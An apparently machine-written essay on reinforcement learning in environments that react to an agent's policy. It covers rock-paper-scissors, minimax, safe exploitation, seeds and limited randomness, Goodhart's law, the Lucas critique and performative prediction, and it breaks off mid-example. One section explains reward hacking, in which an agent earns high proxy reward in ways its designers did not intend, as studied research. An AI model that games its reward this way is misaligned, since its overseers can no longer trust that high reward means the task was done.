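# Predictable policies and reward processes that react to them

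## What it means for a reward to react to the agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Its environment is everything outside it that determines the results of its actions. Most of the theory assumes a fixed environment, in which the reward for an action depends on the situation and the action, not on how the agent tends to choose. This assumption fits many problems, but it fails when something in the environment can work out the agent's habits and respond to them. Opponents in games often do this. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) adds predictors, markets, users and institutions, all of which can form expectations about an agent and act on them.

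In the first case, a rock-paper-scissors player always throws rock against a machine with fixed odds of 30% rock, 30% paper and 40% scissors. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Rock beats the machine's scissors 40% of the time and loses to its paper 30% of the time, so it scores 0.1 per round on average. Paper averages −0.1 and scissors 0. Always throwing rock is not a weakness here, because no other way of playing scores more on average, however many rounds they play.

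If a person replaces the machine, for a few rounds she may do no better than it did. Then she notices that the player always throws rock, starts throwing paper, and wins every round after that. The rules are the same, but the opponent's throw now depends on the player's habit, and so does the reward for throwing rock.

### Why a fixed environment never calls for randomness

The machine with fixed odds is an instance of the multi-armed bandit, the simplest problem in the field. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as a room of gambling machines, each with its own distribution of payouts, where the agent pulls one arm at a time and tries to collect as much as it can. For the machine with fixed odds, the three arms are rock, paper and scissors.

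A bandit has only one situation. Most tasks have many, and the standard model for them is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has taken a given action in a given state;
- a reward function, which gives what the agent earns on the way.

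A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a mixed policy chooses among several at random with set probabilities. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually discounting later rewards so that they count for less. The transition and reward functions take the state and the action as inputs, but not the policy, so their outputs are the same whether the agent chose that action deterministically or at random.

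It follows that some deterministic policy is always optimal. With a single state, write r(a) for the expected reward of action a and π(a) for the probability that the policy π gives it. The policy then earns

V(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a),

summed over the actions. This is a weighted average of the numbers r(a), and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Against the machine above, half rock and half scissors earns 0.05, midway between 0.1 and 0. A mixture can tie with the best action if it mixes only actions that are equally good, but it cannot beat it.

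The same argument works with many states if we replace r(a) with the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. That value does not depend on how the agent chose a, so in each state the agent can put all its probability on the action with the highest value and lose nothing. Littman states in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary (unchanging over time).

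Once the opponent has noticed the player's habit, the reward for rock depends on how often the player throws rock, so r(a) becomes r(a, π). For any given policy, the average reward is still no larger than the reward for the best action. But moving all the probability onto that action changes the policy, which changes the rewards, so the action may no longer be best. An environment is policy-dependent if its rewards or transitions depend directly on the policy in this way.

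### What the environment may know

How much this matters to the agent depends on what information about the agent is used to determine the reward. It is convenient to say that the reward process "knows" this information, which need not imply that it has a mind. There are four cases.

In some environments, such as a slot machine with fixed odds, the chance of a reward from each arm doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between them. Being predictable does the agent no harm there, so it doesn't need to randomise to protect itself. An agent that is still learning has reason to vary its actions, because it can only learn an arm's odds by pulling it, but once it knows which arm is best, further variation is at best harmless.

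An environment may have access to the agent's past actions, as the person who notices does. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish opponents who learn from those who do not. If the opponent's policy is fixed, even if it is random, the agent faces an ordinary MDP and single-agent methods are enough. Those methods can fail when the opponent adapts its choices to the history of the game.

In this case, the environment can sometimes still count as fixed, because the history can go into the state. Consider an opponent who always throws whatever would have beaten the agent's previous throw. After rock she throws paper, so the agent should throw scissors. She answers scissors with rock, so the agent should throw paper. She answers paper with scissors, so the agent should throw rock again. An agent that follows this cycle wins every round after the first. If the state includes the agent's previous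 throw, the environment is fixed and the best policy is deterministic, as the theorem requires. An even mixture of the three throws would earn only zero on average.

The agent can rely on the cycle only if it knows the opponent's rule. If she looks for patterns three throws long, she beats the cycle as surely as she beats constant rock. Choosing each throw at random with equal probability earns zero on average against her and against any other rule that uses only past throws, because earlier throws carry no information about the next one. Randomising therefore prevents an opponent from using past throws to predict the next, even if the agent knows nothing about that opponent.

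An environment may know the agent's action probabilities. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has learned that the agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. She cannot predict the next throw, but she knows that paper is her best reply, and she will profit from it over many rounds. The agent can prevent this only by playing all three with equal probability. A long record of past actions gives an observer much the same knowledge, because anyone who has watched a constant policy for thousands of rounds can estimate its probabilities from how often it chose each action.

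Mixed policies matter most here. Any deterministic policy in rock-paper-scissors can be beaten consistently, and Littman attributes the need for randomness to the agent's uncertainty about the opponent's current move and the requirement that it avoid being "second guessed". *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, makes the more general point that some policy-dependent environments have no deterministic optimum. (The title refers to Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about an agent who faces a predictor.) Randomizing does not solve every problem that arises when others react to the odds, though. If other drivers cut in on a self-driving car because it usually gives way, tossing a coin only changes how often the car gives way, and the drivers can respond to the new rate.

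Finally, the environment's response may depend on the exact action the agent is about to take, as when a rock-paper-scissors opponent sees the agent's hand forming and has time to counter it. The agent loses whatever it throws, so randomising doesn't help. The theorem applies again because the reply depends only on the action. Each action therefore has a fixed expected reward, including the effect of the reply, and no mixture beats the best action. This holds even if the prediction is imperfect. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP can model a predictor who guesses the action itself with some fixed accuracy, provided the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. An agent can therefore be forced to randomise only between the two extremes, since some deterministic policy is optimal both when the environment has no information about the agent and when it has access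 to the next action.

A program's random draws usually come from a generator that computes them from a single starting number, called the seed. Someone who has the program but not the seed can work out only the probabilities of its next action, while someone who has both can compute the action exactly. A related theorem covers online algorithms, which must answer requests one at a time without seeing later ones. It shows that randomising gives such an algorithm no advantage against an adversary who knows the random number generator's output.

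### How a policy becomes known

The most ordinary way for a reward to react to an agent is through the agent's past behaviour. An opponent can learn to exploit a policy this way without forming a description of it, as an experiment by Littman shows. He trained agents to play a simple version of soccer, with two players and a ball on a four-by-five grid. Two of the agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state and, once trained, takes the action with the highest estimate. He then froze their policies and trained a new challenger against each one, also by Q-learning. Neither frozen policy won a game against its challenger, in about 5,500 completed games for one and 1,200 for the other. The challengers had no access to the frozen agents' code and kept no record of their moves. They learned only which of their own actions worked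 best in each position, which was enough against a deterministic policy.

An agent's past behaviour takes time to accumulate and covers only the situations that have come up. When many copies of one system are in use, the delay disappears, because people who have dealt with some copies have expectations about the next one before it has done anything. Bell and colleagues mention drivers who have met other vehicles of the same type, or have merely read about them. Their other example is a recommendation system. Someone who would like to watch a cat video may decline because she knows what it will do to her recommendations for weeks. The success of a recommendation then depends on how the system generally makes recommendations, as well as on the video.

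A third source is the system itself, meaning its source code or, for a neural network, its weights (the numbers set by training). Bell and colleagues observe that extracting exact action probabilities from code may be infeasible, but that anyone who can run the code can estimate them by sampling. For an action that the agent takes half the time, 100 runs give an estimate with a typical error of about five percentage points, and 10,000 runs reduce the error to about half a point. A slight change in the policy shifts these estimates only slightly, so an observer who relies on them will also respond smoothly.

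Running a copy of the agent can reveal what the agent would do in situations that have not arisen, which observation can't. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) presents a collection of environments that work this way. It opens with the example of an obstacle course in which spikes appear if you would have stepped on a button, had there been one.

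In Tempting Button, one of the environments, each turn has a 25% chance of presenting a button. Pushing it gives a reward of +1, and not pushing it gives −1. If there is no button, the agent's action has no effect. The environment instead simulates the agent to find out whether it would have pushed a button, and gives −1 if so and +1 if not. An agent that pushes with probability p averages 0.5 − p per turn, so its average ranges from −0.5 if it always pushes to +0.5 if it never does. The best policy is therefore deterministic even though the environment reacts to the policy, because the agent gains nothing by keeping its next move secret.

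Standard learning agents did badly at it. Alexander and colleagues ran four common algorithms for 100,000 steps each, with five different random seeds. Q-learning averaged −0.45 per turn, and DQN, its neural-network version, averaged −0.47. Of two methods that adjust the policy directly, A2C averaged −0.50 and PPO −0.24. The agents did badly because pushing the button is rewarded whenever there is one, and pushing has no later consequences. In the rooms without a button, the reward does not vary with the action taken, so a learner that credits rewards to actions cannot connect the reward there with its behaviour in the rooms that have one.

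The same paper gives a small proof that simulating an agent can reveal differences that observing it cannot. Two agents can act identically in every situation that either will ever reach and still earn different rewards. Suppose one always takes action a, and the other does too, except that it would take b if its previous action had been b, which never happens. An environment that begins by testing a simulated copy of the agent on this impossible history can give the first agent a reward of 1 and the second 0, even though no record of their behavior, however long, would distinguish them. The environment could not get the same effect by letting the real agent act, rewinding the world and sending it down another path, because the agent would remember the first attempt and might act differently on the second.

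### Reaction without an opponent

A reward process can react to a policy without involving an adversary. The game examples have one, but Tempting Button consists only of a four-line reward rule and a call to the agent's own code, and it gives a good reward to any agent that would leave the button alone.

Some environments reward predictability, which is a serious weakness in rock-paper-scissors. In the first version of their paper, Alexander and colleagues list one that rewards the agent for being deterministic. It queries the agent for its action more than once and checks that the answers agree, so a mixed policy is a handicap. Another counts the computing steps the agent uses and rewards quick responses. This reward depends on more than the policy, since two programs with identical action probabilities could receive different amounts.

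People fall somewhere between these simple rules and a perfect opponent. The user who skips the cat video wants the recommendations to be good. Drivers who take advantage of a cautious car may have good or bad reasons, and Bell and colleagues deliberately leave this open. Because their model does not assume that others respond rationally, they say that some of the situations it covers do not fit easily into game theory, where each player pursues its own goal. They also expect most real settings to be only partly policy-dependent. Much of what a car meets on the road, for example, responds to the car's actions and not to its policy. An agent that treats every reaction as an attack will guard against losses that nobody is trying to inflict, and it will lose reward by doing so in an environment like the one that rewards determinism.

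## Rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the policy

Suppose the opponent has learned the agent's probabilities, though not its next throw, and replies to them as well as she can. Write the policy as (r, p, s), the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. If the opponent throws paper, the agent wins a point with scissors and loses one with rock, so it earns s − r on average. Against scissors it earns r − p, and against rock p − s. The opponent can work out all three numbers, and she chooses the throw that leaves the agent with the smallest. The policy is therefore worth

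V(r, p, s) = min(s − r, r − p, p − s).

| Policy (r, p, s) | Against paper | Against scissors | Against rock | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always rock (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mostly rock (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The opponent does not need to randomize. Against the second policy, she throws paper every time. She beats rock in half the rounds, draws with paper in a quarter and loses to scissors in a quarter, so she gains 0.25 per round on average.

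No policy does better than the uniform one. The three payoffs add up to zero, because r, p and s each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So the smallest payoff cannot be positive, and it is zero only if all three payoffs are zero, which requires r = p = s.

Against this opponent, a mixture of policies can do better than every policy in it, which is impossible in a fixed environment. Constant rock, constant paper and constant scissors are each worth −1, while an even mixture of the three is worth 0. The mixture does better because the opponent has to choose one throw against all three possibilities, and any throw that beats one of them loses to another.

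### Exploitability and the minimax theorem

A policy's worst case is its average payoff against a best response, the opposing strategy that lowers that payoff most. The maximin policy has the highest worst case, and in rock-paper-scissors it is uniform play. A policy's exploitability is v minus its worst-case payoff, where v, the value of the game, is the payoff the maximin policy secures (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*). In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, so the three policies in the table have exploitabilities of 1, 0.25 and 0. Measuring from v matters in games that favour one side, because the disadvantaged player may lose on average without making any mistake.

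Exploitability changes smoothly with the probabilities. A player who throws rock 34% of the time and the others 33% each loses at most 0.01 points per round on average, or 10 points in a thousand rounds. Luck moves the score of a match that long by about 26 points either way, so an opponent would need many more rounds to profit reliably from the bias, or even to detect it.

To see why v deserves to be called the value of the game, suppose that one player has to announce a policy before the other chooses. If both must use deterministic policies, the agent earns −1 when it announces first and 1 when the opponent does. Going second is worth two points. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, from 1928, shows that in any finite two-player zero-sum game (one where each player's gain is the other's loss) this advantage disappears once both players may randomise:

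max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of u(π, σ).

Here π is the agent's policy, σ is the opponent's, and u is the agent's expected payoff. The left side is the highest expected payoff the agent can guarantee if it announces its policy first. The right side is what it gets if the opponent announces first and both play optimally. Both sides equal v. An agent with a maximin policy can therefore publish its probabilities without lowering its guaranteed payoff. No policy can guarantee more than v, because the opponent has a policy that keeps the agent's expected payoff from exceeding v.

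The guarantee applies to expected payoffs, so a uniform player can still lose any particular match. It also requires two players with opposed interests. Jeary and Turrini note that with three or more players, which strategy counts as optimal is still an open question, even in very small zero-sum games.

The maximin policy gives the three throws equal probability only because every win is worth the same amount. If a win with rock were worth 2 instead of 1, and the loser lost the same amount, uniform play would lose 1/3 per round on average to an opponent who always threw rock. The maximin policy would then be to throw rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Paper gets more weight because the opponent now has more reason to throw rock.

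### The price of safety

Against an opponent who always throws scissors, the uniform policy earns r − p, which is 0, while always throwing rock would earn 1. The uniform policy has an expected payoff of 0 against every opponent, strong or weak, because its expected payoff is the same whichever move the opponent makes. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) reports a re-run of a tournament of 25 rock-paper-scissors programs, in which the player that chose at random came 20th. It scored close to zero, while others gained points by beating the weak entrants.

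Whether the agent should accept this depends on what the opponent knows. The argument in *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* assumes an opponent who will have accurate beliefs and act rationally on them, whatever the agent does. Against such an opponent, each policy is worth exactly its worst case, so the agent should choose the policy with the best worst case. The argument gives no reason to play uniformly against someone who throws scissors out of habit.

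An agent that suspects such a habit can shift its policy partway towards always playing rock. The second column below shows what the agent earns if it is right, and the third shows what it loses if the opponent knows its policy.

| Policy (r, p, s) | Gain per round against constant scissors | Loss per round to a knowing opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.43, 0.23, 0.33) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
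| (2/3, 0, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

At first, moving probability from paper to rock while leaving scissors unchanged gains the agent two points for every point it risks, because scissors still protects it against paper, the obvious reply to rock. Once the agent no longer plays paper, it can play rock more often only by playing scissors less often, and each further point of gain adds two points of risk. Tossing a coin between uniform play and constant rock is a worse compromise, since it gains 0.5 and risks 0.5.

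How far the agent should depart from uniform play to exploit a weakness depends on how likely the weakness is. Suppose that with probability q the opponent always throws scissors, and that otherwise it knows the agent's policy and plays the best reply. The agent does best with uniform play if q is below 1/3, with rock 2/3 of the time and scissors 1/3 of the time if q is between 1/3 and 2/3, and with constant rock if q is above 2/3. At q = 1/2, the mix of rock and scissors earns about 0.17 per round on average, while uniform play and constant rock both earn 0.

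This calculation is a small case of the restricted Nash response, which finds the agent's best policy for a modified game where the opponent follows a modelled strategy with a fixed probability and otherwise plays freely. According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), some values of that probability make the agent much less exploitable while giving up only a little of the gain. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the effect in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. Against one opponent who made small mistakes in many situations, a probability of one half gave the agent 46% of a full best response's gain and 6% of its exploitability.

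### Exploiting an opponent safely

The strictest form of safe exploitation would let the agent profit from a weak opponent without risking an expected result below the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, identified when this is possible, and Jeary and Turrini restate the condition. The opponent must play a strategy that is not a best response to one of the agent's Nash equilibrium strategies. Such a strategy is a gift, because the agent gains from it without risk. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, and in a two-player zero-sum game the agent's equilibrium strategies are its maximin policies.

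In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can't make a gift, meaning a mistake that gives an equilibrium player an expected profit. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that the game's only equilibrium is the uniform mixture. Every strategy, even constant scissors, earns 0 on average against that mixture, so every strategy is a best response to it. If the opponent had a fourth throw that lost to everything, using it once would give a uniform player a point, and the agent could then risk that point by playing rock for a round. In the ordinary game, an agent that wants to profit must first risk an overall loss.

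McCracken and Bowling's Safe Policy Selection allows a small amount of such risk. In each round, the agent may play any policy whose exploitability does not exceed its current allowance, and it picks the one with the highest expected payoff under its model of the opponent. It then adds to the allowance the policy's expected payoff against the opponent's actual throw, which may be negative, and a grant of 1 for the first round, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Without the grants, the allowance would stay at 0 and the agent would always play uniformly, because uniform play has an expected payoff of 0.

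The proof of safety relies on the allowance, which equals the grants so far plus the agent's expected winnings so far. The agent's expected loss in any round is at most the allowance, so its total expected loss can never exceed the sum of the grants. An opponent may lose on purpose to build up the allowance and then attack, but she can win back only what she gave away plus the grants. The grants total about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, and their sum grows so slowly that the possible average loss per round tends to zero as the match gets longer.

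Jeary and Turrini object that this proves safety only for an infinitely repeated game. The objection matters more in short matches. After ten rounds, the grants already total 2.9 points, a large share of the maximum possible loss of ten.

In McCracken and Bowling's tests, the method prevented heavy losses and lowered winning scores only slightly. They added it to each of the tournament's 24 programs that model their opponents. Fifteen scored significantly more with it, and none scored significantly less. In 1,000-round matches that a program had lost without the method, its average score rose to −3.7, while in matches that it had won, its score fell by about 4.5 points. The method could not fix a poor opponent model, however, and the strongest programs gained nothing from it.

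Another approach is statistical. The method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* keeps a set of possible opponent strategies. With high probability, the set contains the opponent's real strategy and the agent's payoff stays above the maximin payoff. These guarantees hold only if the opponent's past play is a fair guide to her future play. An opponent who knows how the agent learns can throw scissors until the agent switches to rock, and then throw paper.

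In Li and Huang's method, the agent counts the opponent's actions until some frequency differs from equilibrium play by more than chance would explain. It then computes a restricted response to that weakness. Before playing it, the agent calculates the most that any opponent could win against it, and discards the response if that amount exceeds a preset limit. A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it cannot raise the expected loss above the limit, even against an opponent who knows the policy.

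Li and Huang compared their method with an agent that had the same information about its opponent but simply mixed equilibrium play with a full best response. In Leduc hold'em, that agent's exploitability was 2.04, against 0.15 for their method. The full best response makes the mixture exploitable, just as constant rock does in the coin toss between uniform play and constant rock.

The check requires searching the whole game, so it is practical only for small games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, and programs for it start from approximate equilibria that are somewhat exploitable. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety from the worst case of the agent's actual strategy, so that exploiting an opponent never leaves the agent with a lower guaranteed payoff than it started with. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge and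 colleagues, 2024) likewise starts from the observation that a strategy may be exploitable even if its designers never meant it to exploit anyone.

### What "random" has to mean

All these guarantees assume that the opponent knows the probabilities but not the draw. If she also knows the draw, she can beat every throw, so the uniform policy is worth −1, no better than always playing rock. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* mentions that human players can have subconscious tells that reveal which move they are about to make.

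A program's draws are only pseudo-random, so an opponent who also knows the seed can predict them. If the program starts every match from the same seed, and its throws do not depend on the opponent's, it repeats the same sequence each time, and an opponent with a recording of one match can win the next.

A secret seed can still be too short. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. An opponent who has the program can generate the throws that each seed would produce and rule out the seeds whose throws don't match those she has seen. Each round eliminates about two-thirds of the remaining wrong seeds, so after 25 rounds the true seed is almost certainly the only one left, and she wins every round after that.

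Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, worked out how much such an opponent can earn in general. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random every time, which takes one random bit per round, compared with about 1.6 for uniform rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player has only 100 random bits for 1,000 rounds. The opponent lists all 2^100 possible sequences of moves. In each round she predicts the move that most of the remaining sequences have for that round, then removes the sequences that turned out wrong. Every mistaken prediction removes at least half the list, so she can be wrong at most 100 times. Budinich and Fortnow prove that she earns at least 0.9 points per round on average, which is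 the fraction of the needed randomness that the player lacks.

No computer could list 2^100 sequences, so an opponent would need a faster method. Budinich and Fortnow show that, for players limited to feasible computation, a short seed is enough for a near-equilibrium if and only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography assumes that they exist, but nobody has proved it. If they do, a cryptographic generator can turn a short seed into a long sequence whose next bit no feasible method can guess much better than a coin toss. If they do not, *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that an efficient opponent can profit from any efficient player who uses even one random bit fewer than the number of rounds. A generator built only to pass statistical tests may still be predictable, because output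 that looks random can reveal the generator's internal state.

Even uniform play can appear exploitable when measured. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) estimated a policy's exploitability by taking its worst average result against 43 programs in 1,000-round matches. Constant rock lost all 1,000 points to at least one program, and the estimate for uniform play was 9.31 rather than 0. They suggest this is because the method picks the worst of many noisy averages and because random number generators are deterministic. Noise probably explains most of the 9.31, because a program in the same collection that also plays uniformly scored only 1.2 when they averaged over 1,000 matches against each opponent.

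## Goodhart's law when others respond to the policy

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent has watched an opponent for many rounds and found that she throws rock 25% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 50%. Against that mixture, rock earns an average of 0.25 points a round, scissors earns 0 and paper loses 0.25, so the agent switches to always throwing rock. Once the opponent notices, she always throws paper, and rock earns −1 a round. If she takes 40 rounds to notice, the agent wins about 10 points before she does and loses them in the next 10 rounds. The agent measured the reward for rock accurately under its old policy, but used that measurement to choose a new policy, which changed how the opponent played.

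The British economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in a 1975 article on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his law as the claim that a pattern found in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Here the pattern is that rock earns 0.25, and the pressure is the agent's decision to rely on it. The law is now better known in the form "a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure". That version is much broader and covers many failures in which nobody responds to anything.

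### Four ways a proxy can fail

Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* separates these failures. A proxy is whatever someone optimises in place of the real goal. In the example, the proxy is the average reward the agent has recorded for each throw, and the goal is the reward it will get by adopting that throw as its policy.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, then choosing the option with the highest proxy also favours options with lucky errors. Suppose an agent tries rock, paper and scissors 100 times each against an opponent who plays evenly. All three throws are worth 0, but the best-looking one will, on average, seem to earn about 0.07. With 10,000 trials each, this overestimate shrinks to about 0.007. More data doesn't help the agent that always throws rock, so noise can't explain its failure.

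In extremal Goodhart, heavy optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. Taller people tend to be better at basketball over the ordinary range of heights, but Wadlow needed leg braces to walk. Extremal Goodhart partly fits games against an opponent who reacts to the policy. An opponent who overlooks a slight preference for rock may respond to a strong one, and then a moderate policy would keep most of its gain. But an opponent who knows the agent's probabilities responds fully even to a slight preference.

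Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a system changes the relationship that the action relied on. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, which then slow the wind. They note that this can happen even when the original relationship is understood correctly and with certainty. Garrabrant's test is whether the problem disappears when we select cases that already have a high proxy value instead of causing them. In the rounds where the agent happened to throw rock under its old policy, rock earned 0.25 on average. It stopped earning that when the agent made rock its policy, so by this test the failure is causal.

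It is also adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent with different goals breaks the relationship between proxy and goal. For example, aspiring basketball players might lie about their height to a scout who selects for it. Garrabrant calls this the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. Both labels can apply because "adversarial" identifies who acts and "causal" describes how the relationship breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant say that other agents can produce any of the earlier types of effect.

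One objection to the taxonomy is that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful, and that it is defined by the presence of agents while the other categories are defined statistically. Manheim came to a similar view of the joint paper. In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he calls its treatment of the adversarial case incomplete and too focused on a regulator facing an agent. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the category with five:

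- accidental steering, where several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate;
- coordination failure, where agents with compatible goals get in each other's way;
- adversarial misalignment, where an opponent seeks out the cases that the victim's model handles badly;
- input spoofing and filtering, where an opponent controls the evidence from which the victim learns;
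- goal co-option, where an opponent changes the victim's goal or exploits quirks in it.

The opponent who notices that the agent always throws rock and responds with paper is a case of adversarial misalignment. If she had thrown scissors to lure the agent into rock, that would be input spoofing, and the agent's records would have been misleading from the start. The drivers who cut in on a cautious self-driving car may belong under accidental steering, since Manheim's definition of it allows malice but doesn't require it.

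The finer categories are useful because the remedies differ. For adversarial Goodhart, Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret, at least when the adversaries are not superintelligent, but he admits that little is known about how to avoid the problem. Secrecy gives an agent limited protection if others can watch it act, and is irrelevant when nobody is trying to exploit the policy.

### How this differs from reward hacking

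In machine learning, people usually invoke Goodhart's law to explain reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of this in which the environment is fixed, with finitely many states and actions, and the agent trains on an imperfect proxy for the true reward function.

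Karwowski and colleagues generated many such environments, including grid worlds, random MDPs and trees, and optimised the proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. They explain the fall geometrically. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, and in a fixed environment the expected reward is a linear function of those frequencies. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, moving towards a higher proxy value at first raises both. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

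This explanation holds only if the environment is fixed. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the policy, the payoff is not linear, which is why a mixture of three bad policies could be better than any of them.

The two failures also affect the agent's reward differently. In reward hacking, the agent's reward stays high even though the true goal is not met. When the agent always throws rock, its reward drops from 0.25 to −1. The agent was supposed to maximise exactly this reward but predicted it wrongly, so there is no proxy reward to correct.

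A remedy for a poor proxy may not work when others respond to the policy. Karwowski and colleagues use a bound on how far the proxy may be from the true reward to derive a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward can fall. Stopping early helps little against an opponent who knows the policy, since a rock-paper-scissors player who throws rock half the time already loses 0.25 per round. Both problems can also occur together. A recommendation system may train on clicks, a poor proxy for what users value, while users change their clicking habits because they know how the system works.

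### The Lucas critique

Economists had the same problem with government policies. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued against using large statistical models of the economy to predict a new policy's effects. Researchers had fitted those models to data from earlier policies. The relationships in the models came from the decisions of households and firms, which depended partly on what they expected the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and so changes the relationships used to predict its effects.

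The standard example is the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which high inflation went with low unemployment. A government might try to exploit it by raising inflation permanently. But firms would come to expect the higher inflation and adjust their hiring, and the extra employment would disappear. In this report's notation, the government would be treating the reward as r(a) when it is r(a, π).

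Fort Knox, where the United States keeps much of its gold, is another example. Nobody has ever robbed it, so past data show no connection between the number of guards and the number of robberies. Someone who looked only at those data might conclude that the guards are a waste of money. A player who has always thrown rock, paper and scissors evenly can make the same mistake. If the opponent has also played evenly, every throw has earned 0 on average, so always throwing rock looks harmless. In both cases, the record looks that way because of the policy that someone is thinking of abandoning.

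Lucas's critique led economists to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, resources and technology, and to use that to predict how people will respond. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent can do this easily. It knows the opponent wants to win, so it can predict that she will answer rock with paper even if it has never seen her do so. But the method requires a reliable account of what people want, and in many settings nobody has one.

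### Prediction that changes its target

Some work in machine learning leaves out that account and describes only how the data change when a model changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. This can happen even if the applicant knows nothing about the bank's model and has no wish to defeat it.

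In their framework, θ stands for the parameters of a model, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying it. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. Perdomo and colleagues then define two goals:

- A model is performatively optimal if its average loss on D(θ) is the lowest that any model achieves on the data which that model itself produces.
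- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the stable model produces.

A deployed model is stable if no other model would fit the resulting data better. Retraining on those data will then return the same model. To test whether the model is optimal, we instead compare how well each model fits the data that its own deployment would produce. The same distinction applies to policies, and a policy is stable if it is optimal for the environment that its deployment produces. This is close to what philosophers call a ratifiable policy, which only takes actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy.

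Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version, a feature of the coin gives it a 70% chance of heads, and that chance rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the forecast is above 50%. A second kind of coin is the mirror image and favours tails. The model can vary how far its forecasts are from 50%.

| Model | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
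| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecast is correct. The optimal model's forecast is exaggerated, but its error is lower because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Lower error would be a doubtful benefit if a bank achieved it through forecasts that push people into default. "Optimal" here means only that the model minimizes its loss function, which may still be a poor proxy for the intended goal.

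The response D(θ) can also come from people who act strategically. If loan applicants change their details to get a better score, the performatively optimal classifier is the bank's best choice when it moves first and the applicants then respond, which is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the policy, the performatively optimal policy is the maximin policy, which is uniform play. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of strategic settings, distinguishes the other models it covers from performative prediction, which makes smoothness assumptions about the response and does not focus on people's utility functions.

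### When retraining settles down

A common reaction to a change in the data is to retrain on the latest batch. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation, and a simple example shows what it can do. Suppose a fund buys x units of an asset on the same day every month. Other traders expect it to buy y units, and they push up the price beforehand. The fund's payoff is

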